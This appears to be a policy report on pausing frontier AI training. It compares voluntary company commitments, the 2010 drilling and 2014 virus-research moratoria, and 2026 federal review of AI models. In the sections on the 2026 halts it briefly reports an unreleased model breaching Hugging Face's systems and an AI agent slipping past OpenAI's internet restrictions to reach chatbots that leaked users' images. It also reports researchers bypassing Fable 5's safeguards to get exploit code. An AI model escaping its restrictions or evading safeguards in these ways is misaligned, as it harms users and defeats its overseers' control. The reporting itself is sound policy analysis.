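In July 2023, four months after the letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. These were much less demanding than the pause the letter had called for. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

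None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop training. The July text applied to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which presupposed that companies would train the systems covered by the letter's proposed pause. The commitment that came closest to slowing development was red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. It could delay a model's release but did not limit how the company trained the next one.

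*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on whether companies kept these promises. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored every company one or zero on each, for a total of 480 scores. A one required public evidence from the company itself, dated 2024 or earlier. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

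The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The table shows their results alongside the average for all 16 signatories.

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
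| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% |
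| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% |

The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%. The 23% average for protecting weights includes full marks for Palantir, which the paper's text lists at zero. With a zero for Palantir, the average is 17%, the figure in the abstract.

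A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Some high scores also mean little, since many companies got the maximum score for marking AI-generated audio and images because they had no models that produced either.

The study also has no data on what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments fitted the first group's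 existing business better.

Vague wording made the commitments easier for companies to meet. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Meta also claimed that publishing material about its models met the information-sharing commitment, but the researchers did not accept this. They recommend that future commitments specify what companies must do to fulfil them, fit each company's business and require public evidence. The September 2026 accord partly addresses the need for public evidence by using outside auditors.

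### Written promises to stop

Several companies wrote conditions for halting development into their own safety policies, though the White House had not asked them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions among the features that company safety frameworks share. Governments encouraged this. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if safeguards were missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves.

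Anthropic made the most explicit promise and has changed it the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. According to PC Gamer's quotation, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. By then, though, the company had made the promise easier to keep. It had doubled the maximum interval between some evaluations to six months, and version 2.2 no longer required the company's current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the relevant threats did not call for that protection.

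In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

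The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay development remain, both for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

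Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. A government halt would address Anthropic's main objection to pausing, since rivals would have to stop too. But it would not by itself trigger either promise, because a rival can stop training without showing that its models are safe.

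OpenAI kept a stopping clause for longer. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 revision replaced this ban with a condition for continuing. Safeguards for a model at the Critical level must "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Here too, a rival's conduct could weaken the commitment, because the revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

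### Three halts in 2026

OpenAI's clause was tested in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, and on 7 August the company determined that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring system increased the computation needed for monitored work by about 20%.

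OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were nearing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A company's promise is weak if it can revise its rules just as they begin to constrain it, although the changes so far have tended to make the rules stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

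That month OpenAI stopped again. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), relays TechCrunch's account that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a series of incidents. In one, an AI agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, which leaked users' images. No such incidents prompted the pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei, who says Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

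These halts show that companies will sometimes make a real sacrifice without an order, but they were much less demanding than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. That pause would have lasted six months, on terms the companies had no part in setting. The two halts with a published length lasted two weeks and at least six weeks. OpenAI kept smaller runs going during its August halt, and each company chose when to stop and could restart when it liked.

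Visibility probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of cost. The August halt followed a breach of another company's systems that OpenAI could hardly ignore. Outsiders learned the details of all three halts from the companies themselves, and OpenAI did not disclose the September halt until the end of November. Publicity can give a company a reason to stop, or to say that it has, but competitors still cannot confirm that its chips are idle.

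Competitors' conduct seems to affect how long a company will pause more than whether it will pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training while rivals carried on, but neither has promised a long halt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now argue for shared safety standards partly so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, according to 凤凰网. Pichai made a similar point about governments in 2023. On this evidence, a non-binding request to pause for a few weeks would have a fair chance of success with at least two companies, but a request for six months would probably fail unless officials could show each company that the others had stopped.

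## Two earlier federal pauses: offshore drilling in 2010 and virus research in 2014

No AI company has yet had to respond to a federal order to stop training, but the government has halted risky work in other fields. Apart from the wartime closing of gold mines, which was meant to free labour, the two most useful cases are a 2010 moratorium on deepwater oil drilling and a 2014 pause on certain virus experiments. Both followed accidents, and each time officials stopped the work before deciding what would make it safe to resume. The Interior Department could order oil companies to stop drilling, while the health agencies mostly relied on their control of research money.

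### The drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months. President Obama gave the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to recommend new safety measures. Judge Southwick's appeals court opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013) describes what followed. Salazar's report, released on 27 May, recommended a six-month pause on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs and an immediate stop at 33 wells that companies were already drilling. Salazar ordered the halt the next day, and on 30 May the offshore regulator told companies that it applied in water deeper than 500 feet.

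Salazar was using an existing power. The companies worked on federal leases, and the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act allows the department to suspend operations that threaten serious harm to life, property or the environment. Department rules also allow a suspension while companies install safety equipment. According to the U.S. government's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), the halt did not affect the Gulf's 591 producing deepwater wells or its more than 4,500 shallow-water ones. BP could also keep drilling the relief wells to stop the spill.

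Hornbeck Offshore sued on 7 June, and about 40 other companies joined the case. Hornbeck drilled no wells, but it owned supply vessels and had contracts with nearly all the operators of the 33 wells. On 22 June, 25 days after Salazar's order, a federal judge in New Orleans granted a preliminary injunction against the moratorium.

### Why the first order failed

The companies relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's, and they can uphold an imperfect explanation if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. But they judge the decision on the record the agency had when it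 acted, so government lawyers cannot supply better reasons after the case begins.

In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, Judge Feldman (2010) concluded that the companies would probably win on this basis. One problem was that Salazar's report discussed the greater risks of drilling beyond 1,000 feet but never mentioned the 500-foot limit that the regulator applied. Companies need floating rigs beyond about 500 feet, which was a plausible reason for the limit, but neither the report nor Salazar's one-page order explained this.

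Feldman also found no analysis of the danger from the 33 wells themselves. Most of the rigs had passed inspections since the explosion, and he asked whether one unsafe airplane would make all airplanes dangerous. He saw no sign that Salazar had considered a milder option, such as suspending each rig until it complied with new rules. The report also contained no estimate of how long the new safety measures would take, so nothing in it supported a halt of six months rather than three or nine.

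The report said that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them publicly opposed the blanket six-month moratorium, which was added after their final review. The draft they saw had proposed a halt only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. An inspector general later found that White House officials had inappropriately modified the report after the review.

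The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that Feldman had ignored the emergency and Congress's wish to have dangerous drilling suspended. The objection has some merit. Oil was still pouring into the Gulf, nobody knew why the rig's safety equipment had failed, and other rigs used similar equipment. That was a good argument for stopping the other rigs, but Salazar did not make it in his order.

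Officials who wanted to halt AI training quickly would face the same test. On the day of the order, they would need to explain why the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^25, why a company with a good safety record has to stop too, why a release hold or closer auditing would not be enough, and why the halt should last 90 days. If they cited outside experts, those experts should have read the final order. The Act covers agencies but not the president, so companies would sue whichever department carried out the order. Courts probably would not review a non-binding request in this way, because they review final agency actions, which normally have legal consequences.

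### The second order

For the next 20 days, the companies were legally free to drill, but they showed no sign of starting. On the day of the injunction, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. Six days later, someone at a meeting with the department asked whether drilling could resume, and an assistant secretary replied that a second moratorium was coming. A drilling company's general counsel took this to mean that restarting was not worth the expense. The department asked an appeals court to suspend the injunction, but the court refused on 8 July because nobody appeared to be about to drill.

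The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), issued on 12 July, defined the halt by equipment instead of depth. The halt covered wells drilled with blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, mounted on the seabed or on a floating rig. Salazar explained that the earlier 500-foot limit had been a proxy for the risks of this equipment. Officials would have to defend a compute threshold, another proxy, in a similar way.

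Salazar gave three reasons for the halt. Investigators still did not know why the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had failed, and tests had found problems with the preventers on BP's relief wells. The industry had no reliable way to stop a deepwater leak. The ships and equipment needed to clean up a second spill were already in use on the first. He also addressed the industry's good safety record, noting that the Deepwater Horizon had passed its most recent inspections.

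The memorandum also covered the alternatives that Feldman had found missing. Salazar decided not to allow drilling under the existing rules, set criteria that would let lower-risk projects restart early, or adopt the industry's own list of safer wells. He chose 30 November as the end date because that left time for new rules and for BP to seal its well, and because the hurricane season ended then. He could lift the halt sooner if the dangers receded.

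In Legal Planet's *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again* (2010), the law professor Holly Doremus argued that the fuller explanation should survive review. Feldman was more sceptical, observing that earlier material had anticipated nearly every statement in the new order, although the department relied on 618 new documents. No court ruled on the second order in Hornbeck's case, because Salazar lifted it in October. The case therefore doesn't establish how much more explanation was needed after one judge found the first order's inadequate.

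Feldman later held the department in contempt for getting around his injunction and approved about $530,000 in fees and costs. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2013, over one judge's dissent. SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Southwick reasoned that Feldman had objected only to the failure to explain the halt and had not prohibited a new moratorium, even an identical one. He wrote that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that the department lacked the power to impose the halt. The government can repair a poor explanation within weeks, but it cannot give itself a power that Congress has withheld.

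### What the drilling halt cost and how it ended

The moratorium did less economic damage than many people had feared. The U.S. government report found that 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf in April were still there in September. It estimated that about 2,000 of roughly 9,700 rig workers had lost their jobs or left, and that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months. The wider loss was 8,000 to 12,000 temporary jobs, compared with 23,000 in an early Interior Department estimate.

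Companies kept most of their crews because skilled workers would be expensive to replace, and some used the time for maintenance and upgrades. They were able to keep the crews because they expected the halt to end on time, but they told officials that they could not do so for much longer. Small suppliers had less money to get through the halt. *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reports that Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called the moratorium "a second economic disaster" and that BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers.

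These estimates call for some caution because the government was assessing its own policy. Its economists relied partly on confidential interviews, though the companies they spoke to knew about more than half of the Gulf's drillships and semi-submersible rigs. Local employment figures also showed no large drop, but hiring for the clean-up may have hidden some of the losses.

Salazar ended the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, he explained that BP had sealed its well, freeing clean-up equipment, and that the department had issued two new safety rules. Major oil companies had also committed $1 billion to a system for containing future leaks. Before drilling, each operator still had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly, and its chief executive had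 to certify that it complied with the rules. The regulator also planned to inspect every rig. Operators took time to meet these conditions, and the first permit for a deepwater well of the kind that had been suspended came at the end of February 2011.

### The gain-of-function pause

In biology, "gain of function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversy is about experiments that could make a virus more contagious or deadlier. Scientists do them to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines, but an altered virus could escape from the laboratory.

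Researchers had already tried a voluntary pause. In 2011, a government advisory board reviewed two papers on altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that 39 scientists, including the papers' main authors, agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. It helped that the field was small and that the people doing the most controversial work had signed.

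The 2014 pause on virus research came after several laboratory accidents that year. Government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they weakened confidence that even the best laboratories could handle dangerous viruses safely.

On 17 October, the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them, through the respiratory route. It encouraged everyone already doing such work, with or without federal funding, to pause voluntarily. The government's control varied with the type of funding. According to a list of frequently asked questions that the U.S. government (2014) published in November, it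 had stopped the relevant work under federal contracts, but the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first asked the leaders of 18 projects in writing to assess whether the pause applied. In December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins told the *New York Times* that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since allowed ten of them to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. An exception required the head of the funding agency to determine in writing that the work was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Nearly half of the halted projects passed this test, despite its strict wording. The agency that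 paid for the research also decided the exceptions, and later policies moved the review of risky projects to a higher level.

### Disputes over what the virus pause covered

Some scientists objected to rules based on what they could "reasonably anticipate", because they do experiments to find out what will happen. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to apply before anyone does them. A compute threshold largely avoids this objection, though it is a cruder guide to danger.

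The best-known dispute was over a project that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but required the researchers to stop and report back if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a 2021 hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that met the government's criteria for special review.

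Little is known about compliance outside federally funded research. The government could not make privately funded laboratories stop or report their work, and no count of those that stopped appears to exist. Ping et al. (2015), in *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses*, state that they completed all their experiments before the pause was announced, which suggests that scientists felt a need to show they had respected it.

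### How the virus pause ended, and what replaced it

Officials hoped the pause would last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. It was supposed to end when the government adopted a new policy, and that took an outside study of risks and benefits, two public symposia, recommendations from an advisory board and negotiations between agencies. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department, which includes NIH, put its own version into effect that December. No other departments adopted an approved review process, so the pause formally continued for them.

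The guidance required a department to review experiments likely to create a highly contagious and highly dangerous human virus. Its eight conditions included requirements that the virus be a credible source of a future pandemic, that the benefits justify the risks, that no safer method would work as well, and that the laboratory be able to deal with accidents.

These conditions seem to have been applied to very few projects. Epstein found that only four had gone through the health department's review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the lower-risk parts of another, and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was not reviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

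On 5 May 2025, the day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, and the office missed that deadline. Like the 2014 pause, the suspension applied only to federally funded research. The order also called for a strategy to control other research, including proposals for legislation where the government lacked authority.

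### How AI training compares

| | Deepwater drilling | Virus research | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's hold | Federal leases, permits and a power to suspend work | Grants and contracts | Some contracts; disputed statutory powers |
| Number of actors | 33 wells, about 20 companies | 21 halted projects; others unknown | A handful of companies |
| Ease of detection | High | Low without funding records | High for data centres, lower for what they run |
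| Cost of waiting | Idle rigs, lost jobs, delayed oil | Delayed research | Idle chips, delayed products, possibly a lost lead |
| Test for resuming | New rules, inspections, ability to contain leaks | Adoption of a review policy | None agreed |

An AI halt would be legally harder to impose than the drilling pause. Oil companies need the government's permission to drill each well, so officials could slow them down even without a moratorium, but AI companies need no federal permit to train a model. The 2014 research funding pause is also a poor parallel, because a virologist who loses a grant may have to stop work, while an AI company can pay for training from its own revenue or from investors. Frontier AI companies are more like the privately funded laboratories, which the government could only ask to stop.

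A request to so few companies would be easier to negotiate and monitor, but a binding order could still be challenged in court. Hornbeck sued as a supplier, and chip makers or data-centre builders that lost business during an AI halt might do the same, even if every developer had agreed to it.

Waiting is riskier for AI companies than it was for oil companies or virologists. An oil company with a lease can still extract the oil when a moratorium ends, whereas an AI company may lose customers to a foreign rival that kept training. Virologists could also lose a race to publish, but they had much less money at stake.

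AI companies could also get much more done in a gap between two orders than drilling companies did. Restarting a deepwater rig was so expensive that the threat of a second moratorium kept the industry idle for 20 days. A developer with a saved training run could restart it quickly, and in 20 days the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could complete about two-thirds of a run of 10^26 FLOP. If officials planned to correct a weak order after losing in court, the run they wanted to prevent might be nearly finished by the time they issued the second order.

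AI most resembles virus research in lacking a clear test for when work can safely resume. In the drilling case, engineers could inspect a blowout preventer, and everyone could see when BP had sealed its well. Nobody has an equally clear way to tell whether the next AI model will be safe to train, so a halt that lasted until the government had adopted a satisfactory safety policy could drag on as the virus pause did. Salazar's second order is a better example to follow, because it had a fixed end date and he promised that any new suspension would have its own justification and end date. A deadline would not guarantee that officials had learned enough by then, but they would have to defend any extension in public, and probably in court.

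## Federal review of new AI models in 2026

AI companies don't need a federal permit to train or release a model. But in 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department influenced when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their strongest models to customers, through a voluntary testing scheme, private requests and one binding order. None of these measures stopped a training run, but they show how AI companies respond when the government asks them to hold back a model.

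### Mythos and the cancelled May order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company chose not to release it generally and gave it to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then worked for ten weeks with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies on the approach behind the president's June order on AI security.

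President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. The Next Web quotes his concern that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that Trump had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

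The draft order would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the period at 30. The 90-day review was probably not mandatory, although The Next Web says it was. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts and finds only two notable differences, the shorter period and a new consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. A change from mandatory to voluntary review would surely have been a third. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting among officials over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be delayed the order for weeks.

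### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

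The order counts the access period back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. If a company has a covered model ready on 1 March and allows the full 30 days, its partners would get the model on 31 March. The public would get it later still, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves.

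Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for their "development, publication, release, or distribution". The word "development" matters for a pause because it means the order gives officials no new power to require permission for training. However, the clause does not remove any existing power, and another provision preserves whatever authority Congress has already given to agencies. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue simply because officials had made the voluntary review compulsory in practice.

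### The June directive against Anthropic

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, which was open to the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

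Officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, according to Capacity, a technology news outlet. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* relays reports that the White House called the company at about 1 p.m. on 12 June and demanded that it disable both models within roughly an hour and a half. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The US government told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported that every model it tested, including much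 weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but other researchers could check it by running the same prompts.

The government did not publish the letter or say which statute it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one covering all foreigners everywhere.

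On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It did so in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The settlement went well beyond that repair. A letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters and reported by DW, said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. The restrictions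 had applied to two existing models, but the settlement also covered future ones, on terms that closely resembled the voluntary review in the June order.

### OpenAI's limited release

The federal review of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, began before Anthropic's review had ended. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

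OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The company accepted it as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

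OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model. OpenAI then released it publicly on 9 July. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer. He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

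Officials disagreed in public about whether they had given permission. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying, when the controls on Anthropic ended, that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had received a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. This was probably right as a description of OpenAI's legal position, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market.

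Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages that autumn. On 28 October it offered the model only to selected cybersecurity defenders while it gathered feedback and improved its safeguards, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026). Google made the model generally available on 10 November. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary testing. Officials are not known to have asked for the limited launch, and Anthropic had staged its release of Mythos Preview before the June order.

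| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | Voluntary pause, then no access for foreign nationals | A first release to approved partners only | No known request |
| Stated authority | Unspecified "national security authorities" | None | None |
| What the company did | Disabled both models for everyone | Released to about 20 companies | Released to selected cyber defenders |
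| Time to general release | 19 days for Fable 5; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 | 13 days | 13 days |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have sued over these limits. A lawsuit would have had to move very fast to help, because both companies had their models back on sale in less than 25 days. In the 2010 drilling case, a judge blocked the moratorium 25 days after the order, which was unusually quick.

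### A framework that nobody can read

The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin using them. Staff from leading companies reviewed the text at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites people familiar with the text as saying that it did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

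The exemption for open-weight models is easier to defend on economic grounds than on security grounds. These models were less capable than the best American ones, and a review would burden their smaller developers. However, nobody can withdraw a downloaded model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so testing before release would matter more for open-weight models.

By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling on the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed what the public did not know, including which models it covered, who had access to it and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The question about sharing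 already had practical consequences, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. The White House is not known to have published the framework since.

Secrecy makes a voluntary scheme harder to refuse. A company can show its customers and a judge that it has met every condition in a published rule. Without a published rule, it may have to keep negotiating until officials are satisfied, and it cannot easily tell whether they asked the same of its competitors.

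### Why companies comply without a legal duty

Government contracts are one reason for companies to cooperate with the review. TechTarget questions whether it is really voluntary for companies that work with federal agencies or hope to. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February. Export controls also affect companies that sell nothing to the government, because most AI companies have foreign customers and staff. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls, which gives Anthropic a continuing reason to cooperate.

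Frontier companies also release new models every few months, so an official whom a company ignores in June may be testing its next model in September. Altman expected OpenAI's next review to be "much smoother" because the company now understood the process.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, emphasizes fear most in explaining why companies comply. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he calls the directive against Anthropic an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The timing supports him, since OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the directive. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI might have accepted some delay even without the directive, though it would have had less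 reason to expect trouble if it refused.

The companies also agreed with some of what the government wanted. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and it thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 enough of an advance in cyber capability to justify a phased release. Cooperation also required little sacrifice, with OpenAI delayed by less than two weeks. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how either company would respond to a much more demanding request.

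### Discretion and its critics

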